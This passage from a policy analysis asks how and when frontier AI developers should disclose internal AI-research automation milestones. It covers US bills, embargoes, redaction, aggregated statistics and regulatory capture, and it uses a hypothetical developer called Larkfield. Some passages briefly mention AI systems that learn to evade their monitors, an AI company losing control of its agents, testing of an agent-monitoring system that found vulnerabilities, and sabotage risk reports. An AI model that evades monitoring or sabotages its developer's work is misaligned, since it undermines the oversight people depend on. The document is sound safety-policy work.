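- A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending, would also need a licensed verification organisation to judge whether its safeguards are adequate. This organisation would have continuing access to the company's records and staff, and would report to the Under Secretary at least every six months. Its work would explicitly cover internal use.

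The yearly audit is the public's best chance of learning something before September. Larkfield would have to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). If Larkfield's framework promised extra safeguards once AI did half of the research, and the company had not added them, the auditor would have to describe the lapse. Readers might then learn that the system had reached the milestone, provided that the audit fell between March and September and the redactions left that passage in.

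The July text is also inconsistent about how much of the audit the government would see. One clause requires the developer to send the Under Secretary the redacted report, and another provides for access to a redacted report on request. But a later clause requires the developer to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions. The sponsors presumably meant officials to see the full text, but a company's lawyers could argue otherwise.

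The bill could also delay the report to the public. A developer that releases a model under confidentiality obligations, for reasons of security or national security, may send its transparency report to the Under Secretary and wait to publish it until the first release without those obligations. For example, Larkfield could offer the system to selected security customers in June and withhold the report from the public until the general sale in September, or indefinitely if that sale never happened.

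The bill's largest improvement is to incident reporting. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, notes that the reporting deadline fell from 15 days in the June draft to 72 hours, and that three of the four kinds of reportable incident no longer require harm. Losing control of a model would be enough. Under that definition, OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face break-in to Commerce within three days of having reason to believe it had lost control of its agents. The bill would also create a public register of large developers, but the register would not cover what their models can do.

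The Secretary of Commerce could act on some of this information. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the secretary could suspend or restrict even the internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. PolicyRisk, which summarises bills, puts the limit at about 45 days for a provisional order and 90 days for a final one, which the secretary could renew. The secretary could not suspend a model without knowing about it, so the vagueness of the quarterly summaries matters more.

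### Changes after the November elections

In November 2026, Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not yet agreed to the changes. The new version would add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, which the roundup describes as AI systems helping to build new models with little human involvement. Earlier versions of the bill did not address the subject directly.

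A bill can require "disclosure" to the government alone. In the July text, a "disclosure statement" is a registration form that a developer files with the Under Secretary, who publishes only a list of the companies that have filed. Unless Trahan's new text explicitly requires publication, companies could meet its disclosure duties through another confidential filing. As of 29 November, she had published an outline but not the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

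The trigger also matters, because a duty that began only near full automation would miss the period in which a warning could be most useful. Larkfield's system does half of the research under human supervision, so it might not count as building new models "with little human involvement". It would certainly fall short of the full automation that Ziosi and her co-authors have in mind. Even Anthropic's index put none of the company's work at that level.

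Senator Maria Cantwell's framework has a similar problem. According to Crowell & Moring, it would require developers to promptly report incidents that include "unsafe recursive self-improvement." A developer that considered its own automation safe would have nothing to report, even if outside experts would disagree after seeing the evidence. A bill that IFP endorses avoids this problem because developers would have to tell the government about models that speed up AI research, whether or not they thought the models were unsafe.

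Other members of Congress want to prohibit such systems. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September that would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a federal safety agency exists. One of the bill's criteria for superintelligence is the ability to accelerate AI research. Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill against models capable of recursive self-improvement. Under either ban, officials would still need a way to find out what a company had built, so reporting would become more important. Either ban would also give companies a strong reason to avoid measuring their own progress.

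All of these proposals need a definition that companies and officials can apply in the same way. In June, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticized another proposed federal framework on this point. It noted that there is no agreed method for evaluating recursive self-improvement, and that the framework would have CAISI develop one later with the companies it was measuring. The institute compared this with a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, under which the government had still not decided four years later which incidents must be reported. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, likewise begin their plan for slowing AI down, if that becomes necessary, with thresholds for dangerous levels of automation.

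Congress has little time left to settle this, because any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends at the start of January 2027 must begin again. In the next Congress, Democrats will control both houses but not the White House, so they would need President Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported on 2 December that states were still acting without comprehensive federal legislation.

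### Whether a state could require publication

A state could pass its own milestone law unless Congress stopped it. The June draft would have restricted state AI laws for three years. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, called three years "a lifetime in AI" at the panel Keith attended. He plans to bring back a Utah bill that would make companies publish safety protocols and report incidents.

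As introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would probably block a California law requiring Larkfield to publish its milestone. Trahan's November outline would make the federal rules a minimum, allowing more protective state laws to stand. Industry groups prefer a single standard. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, told the same panel that differing state rules are hard on companies that operate nationwide, especially small ones. That is a weak objection to a milestone law, which would apply to a handful of very large companies and could require the same announcement everywhere.

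A draft bill that Anthropic circulated to Congress has leaked. Zvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, calls it a variation on the FRONTIER Act that is stronger in some ways and weaker in others. He thinks it would override so much state law that it might be no better than passing nothing. Nathan Calvin of Encode, the advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, also accuses Anthropic of writing a separate "frontier compliance framework" with no binding provisions on internal deployment. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to Calvin, listing the company's support for SB 53 among the costly steps it had taken for safety. If Calvin is right, the framework shows how little a company may have to promise about internal systems under a law that lets it write its own rules.

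The White House prefers voluntary action. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The people carrying out these checks would all be insiders or people the company lets in. Investors and founders at San Francisco's Tech Week welcomed the hands-off approach, according to KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump's Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026). A cooperative Larkfield might also give federal testers access in August, under the June executive order on voluntary access before release, but the public would still have to wait until September.

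None of the measures in the table below requires a developer to publish an internal capability milestone before it releases the model, except possibly the reported revision of the FRONTIER Act, depending on its text. The other measures give the public information about a company's rules, its released models and, in some cases, its accidents or audits.

| Law or proposal | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Public output |
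|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, internal use | An assessment of catastrophic risk | Cal OES | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the developer sets | None |
| SB 53, incidents | A critical safety incident | Cal OES | 15 days | Anonymised annual report to the Legislature and governor |
| SB 53, release | Release to outside users | The public | By the day of release | Transparency report |
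| RAISE Act, incidents | A safety incident | New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | The new office's annual report |
| EU AI Act | Training passes 10^25 operations | European Commission | Two weeks | List of models |
| EU Code of Practice | A model goes on the market | AI Office | Around release | Summaries, where necessary to deal with the risk |
| Great American AI Act draft | A release, or an accident | The public for releases; CAISI for accidents | Before release; 15 days for accidents | Framework and safety report |
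| FRONTIER Act (July), internal use | A regular assessment of catastrophic risk | Commerce; state attorneys general who opt in | Every three months, or an agreed schedule | None |
| FRONTIER Act (July), incidents | A critical safety incident | Commerce; state attorneys general who opt in | 72 hours | Anonymised annual report to Congress and the president |
| FRONTIER Act (July), yearly audit | The auditor finishes a report | The public, Commerce and attorneys general | 30 days | Summary and redacted report |
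| FRONTIER Act (reported revision) | Recursive self-improvement | Not yet known | Not yet known | Not yet known |
| White House Accord | None; voluntary | An external auditor and a board committee | None reported | None reported |

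## Designs that delay, redact or aggregate what is published

A legislator who wants something between secrecy and full publication could require that Larkfield's March findings be delayed, redacted or aggregated. How much the public learns then depends on who sets the publication date or decides what to remove, and on what happens if nobody makes those decisions.

### What a delay costs

Under an embargo, readers eventually get the whole report, but by then the company has improved the system it describes. Suppose some measure of capability doubles every T months. During a delay of d months, it grows by a factor of

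2^(d/T)

The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the recent figure at roughly four months.

| Delay | Growth if the measure doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
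|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 3 months | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 12 months | 8 times | 3.3 times |
| 18 months | 23 times | 5.9 times |

Larkfield said nothing from March to September, a delay of six months, and the EPA sometimes took 18 months to release its pollution data. METR estimated a doubling time of only 89 days for models since 2024, which would mean about a 17-fold increase over twelve months, though it later cut its values for recent models by up to 20%.

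These factors don't measure risk. A system that can finish tasks eight times as long may be no more dangerous than before if the company's safeguards have kept up, or much more dangerous if it has learned to evade its monitor.

If growth is steady, readers can correct for the delay. Someone who reads a three-month-old report and knows that the measure doubles every four months can multiply by 1.7. But if AI R&D automation cut the doubling time to two months just after the report was written, the correct factor is 2.8. For a year-old report, it is 64 instead of 8. A delay therefore misleads readers most when research is speeding up, which is the change that a report on research automation should reveal.

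### Ninety days for a software flaw

Software security has the most experience with fixed embargoes. Project Zero, a Google team, looks for security flaws in software, including other companies' products. It sends the vendor a detailed description of each flaw and a 90-day deadline (Google Project Zero, 2019). If the vendor releases a fix in time, Project Zero publishes the details 30 days after the fix. Otherwise it normally publishes on day 90, although a vendor can get up to 14 more days if it commits to releasing a fix in that time. The deadline is seven days if attackers are already using the flaw.

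For more than a decade, Google's researchers had let vendors choose the publication date. Many fixes took over six months, and some flaws were never fixed. Since Project Zero introduced the deadline, vendors have fixed 95.5% of 2,131 flaws in time, and the team has published the other 95 without a fix. Google made exceptions in only 10 cases. The longest was 216 days, for the processor design flaws Spectre and Meltdown.

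These are the team's own figures, and vendors might have become faster anyway. However, Google Project Zero also reports that one vendor's response time improved by 40% over seven years, and that another now issues security updates twice as often because of the policy. It probably helps that exceptions are rare, since a vendor that expects an extension has little reason to hurry.

In July 2025, Google Project Zero began a trial in which it also publishes a notice within about a week of reporting a flaw. The notice lists the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but no technical details. Willis (2025), who announced the trial, called it "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". The notice is mainly for companies that build other firms' components into their products, because they often learn late that a fix exists. The trial was still running in November 2026, when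 the team's *Reporting Transparency* listed flaws it had reported to Apple a few days earlier.

In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025), the security writer Bruce Schneier welcomed the added pressure on vendors but warned that announcing a flaw without saying how serious it is could cause unnecessary panic. He also pointed out that Google benefits when people lose confidence in its competitors' products.

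Larkfield could follow the same pattern by publishing a short notice in March, then its test results and safety case in June. To meet Schneier's first objection, Larkfield should state in the notice roughly how much of the research the system does and how closely people supervise it, since "a major milestone" could mean almost anything.

However, Project Zero finds the flaw and starts the countdown to publication itself, while Larkfield would have to identify its own milestone. It could delay the whole process by not measuring how much work the system does. A law could prevent this by setting the dates on which companies must measure it, as ARI's quarterly filings would.

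The notice would also reveal more than a notice of a software flaw does. Attackers learn very little from hearing that a particular product has one more flaw, because all complex software has them. But very few companies have automated half of their research, so Larkfield's notice would reveal the most newsworthy fact on the first day, and the embargo would protect only the details.

### What replaces the patch

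In software, the embargo can end safely once users have installed the patch, because the details are then much less useful to attackers. The same is true of some AI findings. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents, and had found new vulnerabilities. It makes sense to withhold the details until OpenAI has had time to fix them. If Larkfield's system found flaws in widely used software, Larkfield could wait for the vendors to fix them before publishing the details.

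But nobody can patch the fact that AI does half of Larkfield's research. The system will be at least as capable in June as it was in March, so the embargo needs some other reason to end. Larkfield might ask for time to check its figure, to protect the model's weights better, or to let officials prepare. Checking the figure takes a fairly predictable time, perhaps a few weeks for a second count and an outsider's review of a sample. Security and official preparations can always be improved, so an embargo that lasted until they were finished might never end. Larkfield might also want to wait for the product launch, for commercial rather than safety reasons.

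A 30-day embargo would leave time for the check. Over those 30 days, the capability measure would grow by a factor of at most about 1.2 under either doubling time in the table. Anthropic has already promised something similar. The February 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* commits it to publishing a discussion of an internal model within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. The commitment covers, at a minimum, any model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

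Larkfield could follow this rule and still say nothing in March, because people supervise its system and the research is therefore not fully autonomous. The 30 days start only when the company makes its determination, which may be long after the model began the work. The promise is also voluntary, and Anthropic can rewrite the policy, which had reached version 3.4 by July.

### Who makes the cuts

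Redaction gets a document to the public sooner than an embargo does, but the company usually decides what to remove. In *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), Anthropic proposed legally requiring developers to publish their safety frameworks "subject to reasonable redaction protections", but did not specify who would judge what was reasonable.

California's SB 53 lets a developer remove text from what it publishes to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe the kind of information it removed and explain why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and must keep the full text for five years. An investigator could therefore compare the two versions after an accident. But the law doesn't require any outsider to check the redactions when the company makes them.

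Anthropic's policy provides for an outside check on redactions in some cases. The company may redact its risk reports for legal reasons, to protect intellectual property, public safety or privacy, or for other reasons. The full report goes to many employees, the board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that chooses some of the directors. When Anthropic arranges an outside review, the reviewers get a copy with only the legally necessary redactions. Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days on the report's argument and on whether the redactions in the public version are reasonable.

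Anthropic made five cuts to its report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would secretly undermine the company's work in ways that could later contribute to a catastrophe. It gave the reason for each cut in a footnote. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR examined the general scope of the cuts, the reasons for them, whether they balanced the company's interests fairly against the public's, and whether they mattered to any of METR's disagreements with the report.

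Four of the cuts were labelled "intellectual property protection". METR found that one of these passages was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. The reason given for the fifth cut was public safety, and METR would have added operational security. METR also thought that Anthropic could publish part of one passage with little harm. Overall, it concluded that restoring the five passages would do the company some harm without helping the public much to understand the risk. METR (2025) had also found the redactions in an earlier pilot report justified on balance.

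The reviews are good evidence that Anthropic wasn't using these cuts to hide a weak argument, but weaker evidence about what the company never put in the report. METR had asked more than two dozen questions and learned several new things from the answers. For example, Anthropic had run an automated scan for training environments that might reward a model for seeking power, and the scan had failed to run on 4% of the environments. METR mentioned this in its review but did not examine whether Anthropic should have included each such fact in the report.

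A company can keep its redactions few and well explained by leaving sensitive facts out of the first draft. A list of required contents could prevent this where redaction rules can't, if it required Larkfield to report which tests had failed to run and how many of the system's outputs people had checked.

In its *Frontier Risk Report* on four companies, METR assured readers that no unmarked cut was important to the conclusions. The investigators at OpenAI later gave the same assurance.

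### When an outsider must check

The February version of Anthropic's policy requires the company to arrange an outside review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A model currently counts as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year. A report counts as significantly redacted if a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether the company's conclusions were right.

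The second condition gives the company a reason to redact less, since heavy cuts bring in a reviewer. But this happens only if the chief executive, the officer responsible for the policy, the board or the Trust decides that the cuts are significant. Outsiders can't judge this because they haven't seen the missing text. Employees can object, which may be the best protection in practice.

In April 2026, Anthropic strengthened the check by giving the Trust the power to request an outside review and approve the reviewers. Anthropic published its next risk report in August with one incident redacted, and The Next Web noted that the Trust had not requested a review. METR later reviewed two sections and published its review of the one on automated research on 5 November, nearly three months after the report. If the capability measure doubles every four months, it would have grown to about 1.6 times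 its August level by then.

Having a few outsiders check the redacted passages also catches fewer flaws than letting many people read the full text. With the invented numbers from earlier, 20 independent readers had a 32% chance of finding a flaw that was equally likely to be in the public text or in a redacted passage. If three more reviewers read everything, each with the same 5% chance of spotting the flaw, the total rises to about 42%. With 200 public readers, adding the three reviewers raises it from 50% to 57%. Specialists who can question the company should do better, but a flaw in a passage that only three outsiders have read is still hard to find.

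### The bird flu papers

Virologists faced a similar choice in 2011. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Madison, Wisconsin, had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed between people. The teams sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

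In December, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, recommended that the journals print the general findings but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. Scientists and health officials with a good reason to see the details would receive them separately. The editor of *Science* said that the journal's response would depend heavily on a written government plan for sharing those details.

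The government did not produce a workable plan in time. Officials would have had to decide who could receive the details, and in which countries, and then stop those people from passing them on. Export controls and freedom-of-information law made this harder. In February 2012, experts at a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay, partly because they saw no practical way to set up restricted sharing quickly.

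In March, the US board read revised versions of the papers and changed its recommendation. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's, and both appeared by the end of June. The missing plan was one reason for the change. Fouchier's revision also made it clearer that his virus had not killed the ferrets that caught it through the air, and the board heard that knowing the mutations could help health agencies watch for dangerous strains.

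The dispute suggests that a law should settle, before any report needs redacting, who can read the full text. If Larkfield removes the description of its monitor in March and officials then start arguing about which researchers to clear, the system may be on sale before any of those researchers has read the description. The list would also have to include people abroad, or Larkfield would lose much of the expertise that makes outside review worthwhile.

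Sharing information with only a few recipients also carries risks in software security, a field with far more practice at it. Google Project Zero normally refuses to send its reports early to other organisations affected by a flaw. It has seen such arrangements lead to leaks, slower fixes and inconsistent rules about who gets included. Whoever holds the full text also becomes a target for attackers. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

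### Averages that give companies away

Combining figures protects restaurants or farms well, because there are thousands of them. It works badly for frontier developers.

Suppose a regulator publishes that AI does an average of 20% of the research at three developers. The three figures could be 20%, 20% and 20%, or 5%, 5% and 50%. In the second case, one company is far ahead and may be about to speed up further, but readers could not tell this from the average.

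Yet the same average can also reveal a company's figure. If two of the companies have already published figures of 26% and 10%, the third must be at 24%, because the three add up to 60%. Rounding the average to the nearest whole number doesn't help much, since the third company would still be between 22.5% and 25.5%. Rounding it to the nearest ten leaves the third company anywhere from 9% to 39%, which protects the company but tells readers little.

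When a report aggregates figures from three companies, each company can work out more than the public can because it knows its own figure. If only the company at 10% has published its figure, the company at 26% can calculate that the third is at 24%, while the public knows only that the other two figures add up to 50%. The report therefore hides more from voters than from competitors, although commercial sensitivity is the main reason for aggregating.

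Later reports can reveal still more. If a fourth developer joins the next year and the average rises from 20% to 24%, readers can work out that the newcomer's figure is 36%, provided the others haven't changed. To prevent such disclosures, statistical agencies commonly refuse to publish a figure that rests on fewer than three firms or that one firm dominates. A regulator that applied such rules to frontier AI might often have nothing to publish.

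The average is also useful only if companies count the same thing, which they don't yet do. If Larkfield counts tasks and a rival counts hours of running time, their average has no clear meaning, and readers can't tell because they never see the separate figures. ARI would reduce this problem by setting common measurement rules for its confidential filings.

Annual publication also adds a delay. SB 53's annual report covers only incidents, but if a state published automation figures on the same schedule, a January figure could be a year old when it appeared. At a doubling time of four months, a one-year delay corresponds to the eightfold row in the table.

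Publishing the highest figure in the industry as a range would be more useful than publishing an average. A statement such as "The most automated developer uses AI for 40% to 60% of its research" would show how far the frontier had moved without revealing which company was ahead. The average is 20% whether three developers are at 5%, 5% and 50% or all three are at 20%, but the highest figure would distinguish the two cases.

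### An announcement without a name

Ball and Kokotajlo's 2024 proposal for the Foundation for American Innovation would let the federal AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) announce a milestone without naming the developer. Because the institute would publish a single fact rather than an average across developers, the announcement would not obscure the leading developer's progress.

A developer left unnamed in an announcement might not stay anonymous for long. With five frontier developers, the public would have five candidates, and each rival would have four because it could rule itself out. Journalists would ask all five. Any company that could truthfully deny reaching the milestone would be tempted to do so, especially if the news alarmed people, and four denials would identify the fifth company. The companies could all agree never to comment, but one that wanted to impress investors might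 break the agreement by taking credit.

The wording of the announcement could also reveal the developer's name. The thresholds come from each developer's own safety plan, so an announcement that a model had passed AI safety level 3 would identify Anthropic. To avoid this, the institute would have to translate the finding into a common scale, which the industry doesn't have.

Ball and Kokotajlo also want developers to publish redacted safety cases for their internal models and invite comments, which conflicts with anonymity. If Larkfield published one soon after the institute's announcement, everyone would know whose milestone it was. To stay anonymous, Larkfield would have to hold back the safety case, and independent researchers would not get the document they most need.

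It is also unclear how much withholding the developer's name would achieve. Rivals may race just as hard against an unnamed leader, since they would still learn that somebody is ahead. Anonymity would do more to protect Larkfield from protesters, politicians and thieves. But the public would not know which developer to question, and people who wanted the milestone to lead to better safeguards could only put pressure on the industry as a whole.

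Announcing a milestone without naming the company is more useful as a fallback. If Congress refuses to make companies identify themselves, a prompt, anonymous announcement would still give people months of warning they wouldn't otherwise get.

### Four regimes for a treaty

Kokotajlo and his colleagues compared more drastic designs for Plan A, their proposed agreement between the United States and China. Each government has to be able to check that the other is complying, so both would see much more than they do today, even under the most secretive design. The designs differ mainly in what everyone else could learn.

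| Regime | What leaves the research data centres | Share of algorithmic progress that leaks (rough estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly all code, experiments and results, published immediately | 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Reports that both governments approve, finished models, and the researchers themselves | 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Finished models only; researchers and auditors stay inside | 14% |
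| A halt | Nothing, because large-scale AI research stops | No estimate |

Total research transparency would keep the model weights and much of the training data secret. To make the weights harder to steal, data centres would send out no more than about one megabyte per second, and everything they sent would also go into a free public database. Copying a terabyte of weights at that speed would take about twelve days, so the limit would slow a thief down but wouldn't stop a patient one by itself. Customers' conversations with finished models would remain as private as they are now, Kokotajlo said in an August interview with Lawfare.

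Filtered transparency is a form of redaction controlled jointly by two governments. Auditors from both countries would work inside the data centres and write reports, and the public would see the parts that both governments accepted. Since either government could object to a passage, the public version might contain less than either would have published alone. Under algorithmic security, outsiders would have to trust the auditors almost completely.

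The leakage figures are guesses by people who say they are not security experts and who don't specify how long the leaks would take. Still, moving from total to filtered transparency reduces the estimated leak by only 20 percentage points, even though it removes most of what the public can read about the research. This is because researchers go home with ideas in their heads, and keeping them inside reduces the estimate by a further 33 points.

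If this is even roughly right, companies may overestimate how well redacted reports protect their methods, because their staff can also talk outside work and sometimes change employers. The comparison is imperfect because the estimate for filtered transparency assumes that researchers from both countries would tell their governments what they had learned, and Larkfield has no such arrangement with China.

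The figures also measure the loss of algorithms, so they are a reason not to publish the method but little reason not to publish a milestone. A notice that AI does half of Larkfield's research contains no algorithms, and a safety case contains only hints of them.

Kokotajlo's team fears bad regulation more than secret AI projects that use leaked algorithms. Someone who fears the secret projects more should prefer a stricter regime. The team also argues that companies would stop racing to find better algorithms if they had to share them immediately. For example, a company would gain little by making its models' reasoning unreadable to people if every rival could copy the resulting improvement. Under filtered transparency, it would keep the advantage and might try to persuade the auditors that the method was safe.

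All four regimes assume a treaty that doesn't exist. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he partly regretted writing a scenario in which nothing important happened until the two countries reached a deal. He now thinks serious domestic regulation should probably come first and would make a deal more likely. A domestic law could require publication of test results and safety cases without waiting for China, but it would need a different way to deal with the leaks, because foreign companies could read everything published under it without publishing anything in return.

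### Publish or withhold when nobody decides

All of these designs need a rule for what happens when nobody makes a decision. A law could make Larkfield's report public on a set date unless the company or the government persuades a named official to withhold part of it. Or it could keep the report confidential until an official approves its release. A diligent official with enough time might reach the same result under either rule, but officials are often too busy. If an office receives 40 disputed passages in a quarter and can examine only ten, the other 30 become public under the first rule and stay secret under the second.

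Project Zero's history supports making publication the default. When vendors could keep a flaw secret until they were ready, some were never ready, and a fixed date seems to have made most of them work faster. The bird flu papers also came out partly because scientists normally publish, so those who wanted to withhold the details had to offer a workable alternative. Under SB 53, Larkfield's summaries of internal risks are unpublished by default, and the law sets no date on which anyone must reconsider that.

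The best argument for withholding is that publishing a dangerous passage, such as one describing a way to evade Larkfield's monitor, can't be undone, while an official who wrongly keeps a passage secret can still release it, though late. The right default for each kind of passage therefore depends on how often such passages are dangerous and how much harm they could do.

Suppose each harmless passage is worth one unit to the public and one passage in a hundred is harmful. Publishing all hundred without examining them is worthwhile only if the harmful one does less than 99 units of damage. It is probably worthwhile to publish test scores and the fact that a milestone was reached this way, unless the news makes rivals much more reckless. Descriptions of a monitor's blind spots would probably do too much damage if published unexamined, because many of them would help an attacker. The same is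 true of training methods that would help someone copy the system.

A sensible law could therefore use both defaults. Larkfield's milestone, its test results and the reasoning in its safety case would become public after 30 days unless an official upheld a specific objection. Its training methods and the details of its monitor would stay confidential unless an official approved their release, though cleared outside researchers could read them in the meantime. Successful objections should also expire. If Larkfield persuaded an official in March to withhold a passage about a weakness in its monitor, and replaced the monitor by September, the passage would become public then unless the company gave a new reason to keep it secret.

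## Who checks a regulator that alone is told

Any rule that leaves Larkfield's most dangerous passages with an official depends on that official doing the job well. Suppose Larkfield tells the regulator in March that its system does half of the company's research, and tells nobody else. By June the regulator has done nothing. There may be a good reason, such as a strong safety case. If there isn't, one of four things has probably gone wrong:

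- The regulator lacks the skill to read the report. Its staff see that people check one in ten of the system's outputs, and don't realise how much that could miss.
- The regulator ignores the report. Its staff see the problem, send a polite letter and move on to the next file.
- The developer has captured the regulator. An official who hopes to work at Larkfield next year decides that the problem is minor.
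- The regulator uses the secret for its own ends. Officials sit on the news until after an election, or hint at a shutdown to get a favour from Larkfield on some other matter.

From outside, a regulator that can't understand a developer's report looks the same as one that wants to misuse the secret, and both look like a careful regulator that has found nothing wrong. But the two problems need different remedies, because hiring better engineers would help the first regulator and make the second better at misusing what it knows.

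### What it costs to keep a regulator honest

Economists have analysed how capture works in the most detail. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986), Jean Tirole modelled a three-level organisation in which the person at the top relies on a supervisor to report on a worker. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Tirole applied the idea to regulated companies in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991). In AI regulation, the public is at the top, the regulator is the supervisor and the developer is in the worker's position.

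The public can't see the evidence, but the regulator sometimes finds it. The regulator can hide evidence but can't forge it. If it reports what it found, the public tightens the rules and the developer loses an amount Δ. The developer would therefore give up any amount less than Δ to keep the regulator silent.

Some of the payment is lost on the way. Officials can't openly take cash, so the developer has to offer something roundabout, such as a well-paid job in two years' time. Each unit the developer gives up is worth only k units to the official, where k is between 0 and 1. The most that an official can gain by keeping quiet is kΔ, so the public can rely on a report only if the reward R for making one satisfies

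R ≥ kΔ

If Δ is 100 and k is 0.3, the reward must be at least 30. A reward of 20 would be too small, because the developer could match it by giving up about 67 and still be about 33 better off. To match a reward of 30, it would have to give up all 100.

The reward could be a promotion, a bigger budget or a reputation for toughness instead of money. The public can also lower k, for example by stopping officials from joining companies they have supervised. ARI wants restrictions like this, and would also rotate examiners regularly. If such rules cut k to 0.1, a reward of 10 would be enough. Laffont and Tirole also found that it can be worth giving a company less to hide, even if this reduces efficiency. If Larkfield had to meet the same safety rules whether its system did 30% of the research or 50%, it would gain less by concealing the figure.

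Outside scrutiny also lowers the reward needed to keep the regulator honest. If there is an even chance that a researcher or journalist will expose the evidence anyway, concealment is worth only 50 to the developer on average, and the reward falls to 15. Government-only reporting makes exposure less likely, so the public has to spend more on the reward.

With frontier developers the sums could be enormous. Anthropic's latest valuation had passed $900 billion by June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. If hiding a problem protected 1% of that value, or $9 billion, and only a thousandth of this could reach an official, the official could still receive $9 million, and no civil service pays bonuses that large.

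The model oversimplifies in two ways. Measurements of AI are noisy, so a regulator whose staff are rewarded for bad news might exaggerate it. Capture also often requires no bargain, because officials who work closely with a company's staff may come to share their view of what is reasonable. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised government testers some of its technical staff and a large allocation of computing power. This should make the testers more skilled, but some of their work will depend on the goodwill of a company they are testing.

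### A third party with the same file

In *Tripartism* (1991), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a remedy for regulatory capture. A public-interest group, such as a union or an environmental organisation, would get all the information the regulator has. It would also join negotiations between the regulator and the company, and have the same right as the regulator to take the company to court.

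In the example above, a reward of 20 was too small to keep the regulator honest. If the group also held the evidence and stood to gain 20 from revealing it, the developer would have to give up 67 to silence each, or about 133 in total. Concealment is worth only 100, so silencing both would not be worthwhile. The right to sue also helps when the regulator is merely idle, because it lets the group act by itself, a power the panel of cleared scientists discussed earlier would lack.

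But the developer could try to capture the group as well. Ayres and Braithwaite expected this and proposed making groups compete for the seat. If one became too lenient, a rival could offer to replace it, as an opposition party offers to replace a government.

This seems unlikely to work with a confidential file. Suppose a group has read Larkfield's report and raised no objection. A rival that suspects the group of being too lenient can't point to anything it missed, because the rival hasn't read the report. Larkfield could let every interested group read it, but a report read by a dozen campaign groups is nearly public. Competition might also favour zealots, since a group could win the seat by promising to oppose everything.

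Publishing the group's verdict would help even when the evidence stays secret. If the public learned that the group thought Larkfield's oversight inadequate and that the regulator disagreed, legislators would at least know to ask about the disagreement, though the verdict would not show who was right.

### Thirty-one open findings at Silicon Valley Bank

The confidential filings ARI proposes would go to the government, and ARI models the government's oversight team on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks. Bank examiners can read a bank's internal records, and they write to its managers about whatever needs fixing. Depositors, investors and journalists normally see neither these findings nor the rating the examiners give the bank.

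This system failed at Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), a Californian lender to technology start-ups. On 9 March 2023, depositors withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day. Seven weeks later, the Federal Reserve (2023) published a review of its own work. It blamed the bank's managers first, but also concluded that its supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew, and had not done enough to get the bank to fix the weaknesses they found.

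When Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) failed, it had 31 open findings about its safety and soundness, three times as many as similar banks. Insurance Journal's *Fed Plans Broad Revamp of Bank Oversight After SVB Failure* (2023) reports that supervisors delayed responding so they could gather more evidence, while the weaknesses grew. According to Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight*, the Fed noted risks at the bank every year from 2020 to 2022. Supervisors planned to lower its rating for interest-rate risk, the danger that rising rates will reduce the value of its bonds, but the bank failed before they did.

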